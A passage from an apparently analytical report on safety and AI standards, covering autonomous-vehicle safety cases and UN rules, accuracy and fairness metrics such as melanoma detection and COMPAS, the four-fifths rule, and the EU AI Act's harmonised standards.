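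UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, specifies what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle has to cover. It lists many hazards and mistakes that developers tend to overlook, and it requires an independent assessment. The company must also choose indicators that would show after launch if one of its claims was false. The standard does not prescribe a road test or set a maximum crash rate. An assessor who finds that a company conforms to UL 4600 is confirming that its safety argument is complete and well supported. That finding is broader than a test result, but it depends much more on the assessor's judgment.

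Governments have now adopted a similar approach. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that on 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a model that members of one treaty, including the United States, are expected to consider for their national law. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

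Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. Global Issues instead gave the date as roughly a month after the vote.

The rules combine four sources of evidence, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, describes:

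- The maker runs a safety management system from development until after the vehicles are on the road, with regular internal and external audits.
- It writes a safety case to show that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk within its operational design domain.
- It tests the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. Authorities judge whether the simulations are credible and can demand further tests.
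- After launch, it monitors the vehicles, investigates safety problems and reports them to the authorities. The vehicles record safety data for this purpose.

Each of these covers a weakness in the others. A track test can show whether the car detects pedestrians, which an audit of the management system can't. The test covers only a few situations, so the safety case has to include reasons why they represent the rest. Monitoring can later show that those reasons were wrong, and the fault then has to be corrected through the management system.

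The EU had already adopted similar rules for fully automated vehicles. According to their preamble on EUR-Lex, automated driving is so complex that the performance requirements and tests must be supplemented by documents from the manufacturer.

The global rules contain very few numbers like those in the car seat standard. One requirement is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", but Sidley found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. His remarks appear in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects vehicle regulation documents.

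### When the argument is better than the evidence

A well-written safety case can convince people who ought to have doubts. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its recent safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork to confirm this.

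A long argument can also be unreliable even when each premise is probably true. If a conclusion depends on ten independent premises and an assessor is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. A reader who checks the premises one at a time may miss this because none of them seems objectionable.

Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, raised a related concern in comments to the US road safety regulator on the draft. Under the UN scheme, authorities examine the safety case, but US makers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly steps in after those vehicles are on the road. Consumer Reports fears that without independent evaluation, a safety case would become "a documentation exercise" in which the maker alone decides whether its system is safe enough.

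The benchmark is also vague. The rules require a system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", and Consumer Reports objects that this means little without objective criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed text for the UN guidance, would leave manufacturers to explain how they apply the benchmark. One manufacturer might compare its system with a model of a human driver and another with a list of good driving behaviours, and neither approach would count as better. Two honest companies could therefore both meet the benchmark while interpreting it differently.

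Regulators are still finding gaps. In a paper of September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no provision for assessing them. Japan raised the problem of systems in which a single AI model does everything from processing camera images to choosing the manoeuvre. Assessors have little insight into such a system's decisions, and investigators may be unable to reproduce an accident or find its cause. A safety case that divides the driving task into perception, prediction and planning would be hard to check against a model without those separate parts.

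Defenders of assurance cases can answer some of these objections well. Every test result depends on assumptions, and the maker of a safety case must write them down, where critics can challenge them. The CV-ranking company in the earlier example would have had to defend the claim that "results for sales staff also hold for nurses", and few assessors would have accepted it. The Nimrod's safety case failed partly because nobody challenged it seriously. The remedy is a reviewer who gains nothing from approval and can order tests. Consumer Reports accepts the approach on these terms and asks for independent checks by the regulator or outside experts.

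Monitoring provides the other answer, because the number of crashes doesn't depend on how well a safety case is written. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation, cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver than with human drivers. This is much better evidence than a safety case alone could offer before launch. But it comes from one company in the United States, and the Department for Transport takes it as a comparison with average drivers. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so being safer than average is a lower standard than being as safe as a careful driver.

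Deaths are so rare that even 56.7 million miles without one would, by the 3/n rule, exclude only rates above about 5 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly four times the US average. Regulators are therefore looking for warning signs that occur more often than crashes. The European Commission tested two of them on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The time left before a collision at current speeds scored 0.832. Before these measures can support a safety case, someone has to show that they also predict the crashes of automated vehicles, which may fail differently from human drivers.

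Monitoring also requires a measure of how much a system is used, so that failures can be counted as a rate. Consumer Reports wants companies to report the miles their systems have driven, since 20 crashes in a million miles is a hundred times the crash rate of 20 in a hundred million.

The drawback is that monitoring starts when the public is already exposed. When nobody knows a suitable threshold, Bisconti and Galisai propose releasing a system in stages, with safeguards and close monitoring at each stage. A taxi company might begin with 20 cars in one district and expand only if the data support its claims. Staging the release limits the harm from a bad argument, provided somebody outside the company can stop the expansion.

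### General methods and sectoral thresholds

Much of the difficulty with catalogues and safety cases is deciding how good is good enough. Bisconti and Galisai propose that horizontal standards define methods of measurement, the provider's duties and the form of the evidence. Sectoral standards would add the thresholds, because tolerance for error depends on the use. The same miss rate may be acceptable in a content filter but unacceptable in software that looks for cancer.

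In one example, a horizontal standard on robustness describes tests of how a system performs on unfamiliar data, whether its confidence scores are well calibrated and how it fails under stress. A medical standard refers to those tests, sets a minimum sensitivity and specificity for a stated range of disease rates, and requires the confidence scores to be well calibrated for each group of patients. A railway standard can use the same tests with different limits. Laboratories would need only one set of tools and skills, and doctors would not have to accept limits designed for railways.

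The retinal software shows why the medical standard should include the disease rate. With a stated range of disease rates, a clinic could check whether the certified performance would be useful for its own patients. The assessors of the art installation would have gained less, since no sectoral body is likely to write a standard for films that react to faces. Many other AI products are also unlikely to get a sectoral standard, so their providers would still have to choose their own thresholds.

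Dividing the work can also leave gaps. Bisconti and Galisai warn that the authority for a sector and the authority for AI might each assume the other is checking something. They want authorities and notified bodies to learn to read both layers. A sectoral threshold is also only as good as the method used to measure it. If the horizontal standard offers no reliable measure of bias, a hospital standard can't fix this by adding a limit.

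The proposal works for a general-purpose model once somebody has built it into a product with a defined use. Suppose a company uses such a model to sort patients' messages by urgency. A medical standard could require the product to recognise at least 98% of the messages that doctors consider urgent, in stated languages and with a stated version of the model, and a laboratory could test this. The result would apply only to that product, and not to other uses of the same model, such as drafting contracts.

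Certifying the model once, for every product that uses it, would save a great deal of repeated work. Car regulators are considering something similar for driving systems that a supplier sells to several carmakers. In an October 2026 paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom and its vehicle approval agency discuss approving such a system separately from the car. This could avoid repeated assessments, but it is hard to divide the requirements between supplier and carmaker, the supplier might withhold information, and the law might leave it unclear who is responsible. The paper suggests that the two companies share safety management duties and that tests still take place in the vehicle.

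A general-purpose model raises the same difficulties on a larger scale. A driving system has a defined task and operational design domain, but the developer of a general-purpose model may have thousands of customers and can't foresee most of their uses. The developer could still give all of them test results in a common format, with confidence intervals and a list of what remains untested, which each customer could use in its own safety case.

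Some risks of these models are not specific to any sector. If a model helps a user break into computer networks, the user may have reached it through a homework assistant, a programming tool or the developer's own website. Standards for education or medicine would have no reason to limit that ability, so somebody would have to set a limit for the model itself, before anyone knows which products will use it.

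## Where do value judgements enter technical requirements?

Value judgements enter a technical requirement before anyone sets a pass mark. People make them when they choose a measure, which determines which errors count and how much, and when they collect test data, which determines whose results the measure will reflect. Two engineers can therefore both calculate correctly and still disagree about whether the same AI system is accurate or fair.

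The AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". In machine learning, accuracy means the share of all answers that are right, but the Act uses the word more broadly. In the Commission's request for standards, it means the system's capability to perform its intended task. To show that a system meets the requirement, a provider must select measures, balance them against each other, apply them to suitable data and set a threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) examine these decisions in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, using the example of software that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

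### Which errors count

The maker of one skin cancer app claims an accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that software with no ability to detect it could score about the same. If 2 moles in 1,000 were melanomas, a program that always answered "no melanoma" would miss both but be right about the other 998, giving it an accuracy of 99.8%.

The app may deserve more credit than this. The news report that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite gave 99.8% as the app's accuracy in ruling out cancer, which probably means that 99.8% of the people it cleared had no cancer. The always-no program would match this figure in the general population, but not among patients a doctor has already referred. If 5% of those patients had cancer, the program would be right only 95% of the time. Nobody can interpret the app's figure without knowing how common cancer was among the people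 tested.

Now compare the always-no program with two invented detectors. Each examines 10,000 moles, of which 20 are melanomas.

| | Always "no" | Selective detector | Sensitive detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Melanomas missed | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| False alarms | 0 | 50 | 499 |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 99.4% | 95.0% |
| F1 score | 0 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 80% | 92.5% |

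The useless program scores highest on accuracy, the selective detector on F1, and the sensitive detector on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of melanomas found and the share of harmless moles cleared.

Accuracy gives this odd result because it counts a missed melanoma as exactly as bad as a false alarm. A false alarm costs an appointment and some worry, while a missed melanoma can cost a life. One remedy that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe is to multiply one kind of error by a weight, U. The harm a detector does is then

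false alarms + U × missed melanomas

Ranking the programs by accuracy amounts to setting U at 1. On the numbers above, the always-no program does the least harm if U is below about 4, the selective detector if U is between 4 and 75, and the sensitive detector if U is above 75. A committee that wanted to recommend one of them would have to decide whether missing a melanoma is worse than 75 false alarms, and it couldn't learn that from any collection of photographs.

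Even using such a weight is a value judgement. It assumes that a patient's death and the efficiency of a health service belong on the same scale, which some ethicists dispute.

### Combining the scores

A provider that uses several measures can report them separately or merge them into one. The F1 score merges precision and recall, giving them equal weight. A more general version has a setting, β, that increases the weight of recall:

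Fβ = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

As before, P is precision and R is recall. A β of 2 is usually taken to mean that recall matters twice as much as precision, which sounds right for a disease that can kill. But the selective detector still scores higher, by 0.42 to 0.15, although it misses four times as many melanomas. The sensitive detector has the higher score only when β exceeds about 6.5. Hardly anyone could tell from β how many false alarms the provider was willing to accept for each melanoma found.

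Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore favour separate figures for different kinds of error. The AI Act already requires providers to document accuracy for the relevant groups of people, but it doesn't explicitly require this breakdown. Separate reporting still involves a value judgement, since a provider that demands 90% recall and accepts 3% precision makes the same trade-off as one that sets a high U. But separate figures let outsiders see the trade-off and object to it.

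### Whom the test data represent

Test data should be representative of the people the system will be used on. Suppose a provider is testing a melanoma detector for a hospital where 5% of melanoma patients have dark skin. It collects 400 photographs of melanomas, each from a different patient, and 20 of them show dark skin, in line with the hospital's patients. The detector finds 90% of the melanomas in each group. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 93% for lighter skin but from about 68% to 99% for dark skin, so the test can't rule out that the detector misses three in ten melanomas in patients with dark skin.

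With 200 photographs from each group, the provider would know as much about one group as the other, but the collection would no longer mirror the hospital's patients. Either collection could reasonably be called representative. The Ada Lovelace Institute asks whether representativeness is mathematical, legal or moral, and the answer determines which photographs the provider has to collect.

Developers commonly use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of certain characteristics the same in the training and test data. Somebody has to choose those characteristics. Two sexes, six skin types and four age bands make 48 combinations, so 400 melanomas would average about eight per combination. Developers often settle for matching the proportions of each characteristic separately. The test set might then include enough women and enough Black patients but almost no Black women, and the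 detector could fail for them with little effect on any reported figure.

Other characteristics are easier to forget, such as the type of camera or how difficult a case is. When several photographs come from one patient, keeping them on the same side of the split gives a better idea of how the detector will do with new patients, but it makes the other proportions harder to maintain. Statistical techniques can estimate how much a score would vary between samples, but they can't make up for photographs that were never taken.

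### How good is good enough

The obvious threshold for a melanoma detector is doctors' performance, but doctors vary, so someone must decide whether to compare the detector with an average dermatologist or the best. As with the retinal software, someone must also decide whether the detector's estimated performance or the lower end of the estimate's interval has to meet the threshold.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where a dermatologist checks high-risk patients every year, while other patients get a referral only if their general practitioner notices a suspicious mole. If detection software replaces the yearly checks, it should do better than the dermatologists. If it only helps general practitioners, weaker performance may be enough. If it only decides who sees the dermatologist first, it might be useful even if it performs worse than the doctors. But patients may find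 it harder to contest the software's decision than a doctor's, which is an argument for a stricter threshold.

Some software does a job that nobody did before, so there is no existing performance to compare it with. The provider then has to decide directly how much harm is acceptable.

### Why a risk score can't be fair in every sense

Fairness adds a difficulty that better data and careful weighting don't remove. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the label meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each went on to reoffend.

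Both descriptions of the data were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why, using four quantities that anyone can calculate for each group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. It is another name for precision.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk.
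- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the tool labels high risk.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly labels (1 − FNR)pN of them high risk. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong labels by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

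If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR), the base rate alone determines each group's false positive rate. Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups, and each group has 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct high-risk labels | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong high-risk labels | 100 | 40 |
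| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

People who don't reoffend are four times as likely to be labelled high-risk in group A as in group B. Fixing this disparity makes another measure worse. To lower group A's false positive rate to 5%, the tool could wrongly label only 25 people there. With PPV still at 0.8, it could then correctly label only 100, and would miss 400 of the 500 reoffenders. Raising group B's rate to 20% would mean 160 wrong labels. If the tool still found 160 reoffenders, a high-risk label in group B would be right 50% of the time, compared with 80% in group A.

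In Chouldechova's data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants reoffended within two years, compared with 39% of white defendants. Error rates therefore had to differ between the two groups at any cut-off where a high-risk label meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both. The imbalance in error rates remained at the higher cut-off that some critics preferred to ProPublica's.

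*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for tools that give a probability instead of a label. Its conditions are that a given score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in each group, and that the groups have equal average scores, both among people who reoffend and among people who don't. A tool can meet all these conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or if it predicts perfectly. The formula above has the same exceptions. With equal base rates, equal PPV and FNR lead to equal false positive rates. If no high-risk label is wrong, both false positive rates are zero.

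Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, object that hardly anyone needs exact equality. On five real datasets, they found that tolerating small gaps often allowed models to satisfy all three conditions. For example, if base rates are 51% and 39% and the tolerance is five percentage points, PPV could be 82.5% in the first group and 77.5% in the second, with FNR at 22.5% and 17.5%. By the formula, the false positive rates would then be about 17% and 15%, which is also within the tolerance. With base rates of 50% and 20%, however, the same PPVs and FNRs give false positive rates of about 16% and 6%, a gap well above the tolerance.

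This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the theorem makes fairness hopeless. It also makes the choice of tolerance the key decision. Someone has to decide that a gap of five points is acceptable when a gap of ten is not, and which group will be worse off in each case.

Researchers have looked for ways to narrow the difference between the base rates instead. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) recommends addressing the social causes of the difference, which is reasonable but not something a software provider can do. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who change their behaviour in response to the tool. The statistical conflict can then disappear, but someone must still choose between different people's interests.

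A standards committee cannot avoid choosing among fairness measures by requiring a long list of them. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite list can certify fairness. Whenever the data of two groups differ, a system that satisfies every criterion on the list still violates some other criterion. Adding well-chosen criteria reduces the worst violation that can remain, but never to zero.

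The proof uses a very strict definition of fairness, under which any difference between the groups' data counts against the system. If women and men tend to choose different fonts for their CVs, that difference will show up under some criterion even though it doesn't matter. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a tool meeting three sensible criteria is unfair, but it does mean that a certifier could state only which criteria the tool met, not that the tool was fair. Somebody also has to decide, without help from the mathematics, which criteria are sensible.

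### The four-fifths rule

US employment regulators set a numerical threshold for fairness. If an employer hires 50% of the men who apply for a job and 35% of the women, the women's rate is 0.7 times the men's. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact, so the employer would need to hire at least 40% of the women to meet the threshold.

The rule comes from 1978 guidelines of the EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work, but the ratio alone doesn't decide whether a gap counts. If 20 men and 20 women apply and the employer hires 10 men and 7 women, the ratio is again 0.7, but the gap could easily be chance and may not count. If 2,000 of each apply and the rates are 50% and 42%, the ratio is 0.84, but the gap is far too large to be chance and may still count.

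An employer whose selection procedure shows evidence of adverse impact can still defend it by validating it, for example by showing that the scores predict how well people do the job. If another procedure works about as well and has less adverse impact, the employer should use that one. The ratio of 0.8 therefore mainly determines which employers have to justify their procedures.

Even this modest rule involves a choice about what to measure. If an employer accepts 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.92, and the rule doesn't require an investigation. But the employer rejects women at five times the rate of men (10% against 2%), so a rule that compared rejection rates would have required one.

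The four-fifths ratio has since become a general convention in fairness research, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). Researchers who adopt the ratio may leave out its exceptions, including the employer's chance to justify the procedure. The ratio may not last in the United States. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on unintentional discrimination in hiring, presumably the ones that contain the ratio.

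One expert whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed claimed that the United Kingdom's equality laws would make it illegal to deploy a standard that follows the four-fifths rule. They cite no legal source for the claim, and it is probably too strong, since it is hard to see what law an employer would break by calculating a ratio and investigating when it is low.

Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, explains that EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, where someone is treated less favourably because of a characteristic such as race, from indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage. Direct discrimination doesn't require intent. Indirect discrimination can be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate means. British law, which implemented the EU's directives before Brexit, makes a similar distinction.

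If the employer reaches the 40% by lowering the pass mark for women from 60 to 55, a man with 57 points is rejected while a woman with 57 gets the job, and he could complain of direct discrimination. Treating 0.8 as a guarantee is also a mistake, because an employer with a ratio of 0.85 and no good reason for its selection test might still be discriminating indirectly. A standard could probably use the ratio as a warning sign in both countries, but using it as a target or a safe harbour could lead a British employer to break the law.

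### What the standards on bias specify

International standards bodies have mostly avoided such numbers. According to Roberts and Ziosi, ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report from 2021, treats bias as one kind of accuracy problem and doesn't directly address fairness. It sets no requirements, so nobody can be certified to it. ISO/IEC TS 12791, from 2024, covers the sources of bias, statistical measures of it and methods for treating "unwanted bias", but the user still has to decide which bias is unwanted. IEEE 7003, also from 2024, provides processes and methods for addressing bias.

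Documents like these can help a developer discover that COMPAS's false positive rates differ between Black and white defendants while its predictive value does not, but they don't determine which of the two should be equal. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees thought this was typical, because standards bodies come from a purely technical tradition and tend to settle what a proper procedure is, not the ethical question itself. Other interviewees thought this was the right division of labour, since a standard can offer technical guidance without prescribing an ethical position.

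However, a list of acceptable measures lets the provider pick whichever makes its product look best, which Meding calls "fairness hacking". Northpointe and ProPublica could each have found a respectable measure to support their case. A standard can make this much harder, without favouring one measure, by requiring providers to report the base rate and all the error rates for every group. A provider that emphasises predictive value would then have to report the false positive rates alongside it. Standards can also require developers to justify their choice of measures. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention an ISO/IEC report on testing AI systems that already calls for developers to do this based on the risks involved. An auditor could confirm that the developer has given reasons, but not that everyone should accept them.

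Most of this work assumes a system that sorts people into categories. A chatbot that writes job references does not sort people, so it has no false positive rate. But it might describe men as brilliant and women as hard-working, even if every reference is positive. Experts do not yet agree on how to measure this difference, let alone how much is tolerable.

### What more data would settle

People who argue about a threshold may disagree about the facts, about how to weigh one harm against another, or about who may impose a risk on whom. More data would settle many of the factual disputes. It would inform the weighing of harms without deciding it, and would do little to settle who may impose a risk on whom.

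How many melanomas a detector misses on dark skin is a factual question, and a few hundred more photographs would largely answer it. Other factual questions need better data, not just more of it. Records of reoffending, for example, are usually records of arrests. If the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the recorded base rates will differ even if behaviour does not, and collecting more arrest records would repeat the error. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a similar problem in hiring. Researchers had adjusted a dataset to equalise the base rates, and the usual measures then seemed to show parity. Data from audit studies, which typically compare how employers treat matched applicants, showed that a disparity of about 10% remained.

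Research can establish how often a late diagnosis kills, or how many false alarms lead to surgery, but not how to weigh those harms against each other. Two dermatologists could agree on all the facts and still choose different detectors because one set U at 50 and the other at 100. In criminal justice, estimates of how much worse it is to miss a reoffender than to raise a false alarm range from 2.6 times to more than 15 times, according to Chouldechova. Some of that spread may come from poor data, but part surely reflects how much the estimators care about victims and defendants. The weighting also depends on how a tool is used. Some risk tools are used to offer people support, so a high-risk label can be a benefit and a person wrongly labelled low risk loses out.

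People who agree on everything else can still disagree about imposing risk on others. Someone who photographs a mole with a phone app takes a risk that they could avoid by seeing a doctor. If a hospital replaces its yearly checks with the same software, patients bear the risk of missed melanomas and the hospital keeps the savings. A patient might accept the hospital's error rates, and even its choice of U, and still object that nobody asked for their consent. With COMPAS, false positives harm defendants and false negatives harm future victims, so neither group can consent for the other. Data can show who bears which risk, but whether they should have to bear it is a political and moral question, and people also disagree about whether a standards committee has any right to answer it.

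Some committees would save a lot of time by separating disputes about test results from disputes about values. A provider accused of setting too low a threshold will often offer another test, which helps only if the critics doubt the original results. A critic may also call a threshold a pure value judgement when a small study would show that the detector fails one group of patients, a failure neither side wants.

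### Whether AI is different

Standards contained value judgements long before AI. When US regulators set the head injury limit for car seats at 1,000, they accepted some risk of injury so that companies could build the seats and parents could afford them. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that medical standards also require complex value judgements, and cites the four-fifths rule as a precedent for standardising an ethical question. Rejecting every standard that contains such judgements would rule out most safety standards.

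Fairness requirements for predictions about people differ from requirements for physical products, whether or not AI makes the predictions. Engineers can often ease a conflict between two product requirements by improving the product. A better car seat, for example, can protect both the head and the chest. But when base rates differ, only perfect prediction makes the fairness conditions of Kleinberg and colleagues compatible. They stress that this result applies equally to human decision-makers. Smola and Smola recount that researchers were proving in the 1960s and 1970s that definitions of a fair test conflict, when the tests were for schools and employers.

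So AI differs from car seats only in degree, but the difference is important. The car seat committee had to consider only one use, and the people involved mostly wanted the same thing, since parents want their child to survive a crash. The AI Act covers uses from education to law enforcement, and a weight that suits melanoma detection has no bearing on exam marking. Many of these systems also divide something scarce among people who compete for it, so a change that helps one applicant harms another.

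A single choice also matters more at scale. When a hundred recruiters have different prejudices, an applicant rejected by one may be accepted by another. If they all use the same model, they could all reject the same people. Roberts and Ziosi note that biases in a general-purpose model recur in the systems other companies build on it.

Medicine can use value-laden standards partly because those standards are not final. The Ada Lovelace Institute explains that courts hear expert witnesses on what counts as reasonable care, and that regulators assess new drugs before doctors can prescribe them. A standard for software that detects melanoma could work the same way. Dermatologists could agree on a minimum recall for one use in one group of patients, publish the number of false alarms they would accept to reach it, and revise the minimum if a court or regulator found it too low. A standard for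 software that ranks job applicants would be harder to set this way, because no profession has the same standing to speak for the applicants.

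## What do the European Union's AI standards specify, and what do they leave to the provider?

The European Union's AI standards specify how a provider must look for the risks of an AI system, reduce them, test the result and keep records. They leave the provider to decide how much risk is acceptable. By October 2026 only one of the main standards, on quality management, had legal effect, and the standard on risk management was still a draft.

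The EU is the best test case for system-level standards because the AI Act treats a high-risk AI system as a product that must meet legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. A standard on how a company manages its AI in general can't support such a law on its own.

### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

High-risk systems include AI for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI in products that need an outside check under EU safety law, such as many medical devices. Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set the requirements for both groups, and Article 17 adds a quality management system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text with this year's changes marked.

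| Article | What the provider has to supply | Main document |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | A process that finds and reduces risks throughout the system's life | prEN 18228 |
| 10 | Suitable and sufficiently representative data | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias |
| 11 | Technical documentation | EN 18286, in part |
| 12 | Automatic logs of what the system does | prEN 18229 |
| 13 | Instructions that explain the system's output and limits | prEN 18229 |
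| 14 | Means for people to oversee and override the system | prEN 18229 |
| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | prEN 18229 and prEN 18282 |
| 17 | A quality management system | EN 18286 |

The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard, and "EN" marks a finished one. The AI Act's articles leave most of the technical detail to these standards. Article 15, for example, does not define how accurate a system that marks exams or ranks job applicants must be.

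The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and later revised the request to refer to the final text. The Commission says the request covers ten subjects: conformity assessment and every subject in the table except technical documentation, with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity counted separately. The request leaves out the Act's rules for general-purpose models, but the standards have to work for a high-risk system that contains one.

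### Why the international standards did not fit

The European Commission prefers international standards where they match the law, and adopting ISO and IEC standards unchanged would have been quicker, but many of them did not match the AI Act. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, objects mainly that international work on AI tends to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals.

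ISO 31000, the general ISO standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. For the CV-ranking company in the earlier example, one objective might be to keep its hospital customers. Its software misses 85 of every 100 nurses whom a careful recruiter would shortlist. The nurses never find out and the hospitals seldom do, which keeps the risk to the company's objective small but doesn't reduce the risk to the nurses.

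This objection is a little unfair to ISO/IEC 42001, which does require companies to assess the consequences for individuals and society. But a company can take those consequences into account and still pursue its own objectives. The European Commission says it ordered a new standard on quality management because ISO/IEC 42001 has different goals and definitions. The Joint Research Centre thought some of ISO/IEC 42001's clauses could be reused.

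The brief also criticises much of the international work for focusing on organisations and saying little about a product from its design to its use. It adds that some documents contain only guidance, which can't support a presumption of conformity, and that existing standards did not cover many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI.

In six of the ten areas, however, the Joint Research Centre accepts that a general standard can't or needn't prescribe the details for every product. On accuracy, it doubts that standards could set measures and thresholds for each high-risk system, and asks for rules on how providers choose them, to ensure that the choices are "demonstrably appropriate and effective". On risk management, it wants clear requirements for outcomes as well as processes. The Commission's own experts therefore expected from the start that the standards would leave thresholds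 open but limit how providers could set them.

### The first finished standard

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the quality management standard, on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable on 14 October under the Commission's Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that national bodies voted on, shows how the standard works, although the published text may differ in places.

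In this draft, quality means compliance with the law. A note contrasts this with ISO 9001, where quality also includes meeting customers' expectations. A company can seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification for a single department, but a provider that follows the European draft has to list the AI systems its management system covers.

For each requirement in Articles 9 to 15, the provider then chooses how to comply. It can follow a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited, or a common specification, which the Commission can adopt if suitable standards are missing. It can also use another standard or its own method, but then it must justify the choice and produce objective evidence that the system meets the requirement. In one of the draft's examples, a maker of AI fall detectors relies on a method it developed in-house after a detailed risk assessment. The draft requires the maker to have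 and justify such a method but doesn't provide one.

Under the draft, a provider "can" set up a channel for staff to report concerns, but does not have to. The provider "should" consult people whom the system might harm, including about how much risk is acceptable, but this advice is in an annex that contains no requirements.

Another annex, called Annex ZA, matches the clauses of the standard to the articles of the Act and so determines what the presumption of conformity covers. In the 2025 draft it lists these provisions:

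- All 13 points of Article 17(1) are covered. For the point on risk management, this holds only if the provider also has a risk management system that complies with Article 9, and EN 18286 doesn't supply one.
- The first sentence of Article 11(1), on drawing up technical documentation, is covered.
- So is Article 72, on monitoring the system after sale.
- Article 17(2), which adapts the duties to the size of the provider, is not.

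The list omits Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15. A provider that follows EN 18286 can therefore expect authorities to presume that its quality management is lawful, but not that its data are representative or that its system is accurate.

CEN-CENELEC exaggerated when it announced that EN 18286 "changes everything". In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, praises the standard for turning legal requirements into verifiable processes and expects stronger safeguards against unsafe and unfair AI. EN 18286 can deliver the verifiable processes by itself, but the safeguards depend mostly on standards still to come.

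### How the risk management draft works

The most important of these is prEN 18228, which went to national bodies for a vote in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) defines risk by the probability and severity of harm and expressly excludes risks to the organisation, so the drafters evidently accepted the Joint Research Centre's main objection.

The draft's process begins with the system's intended purpose and the misuse the provider can reasonably foresee. The intended purpose includes whatever the provider promises in its advertising. If the CV-ranking company markets its software to hospitals, it has to consider nurses, even if the user manual mentions only sales staff.

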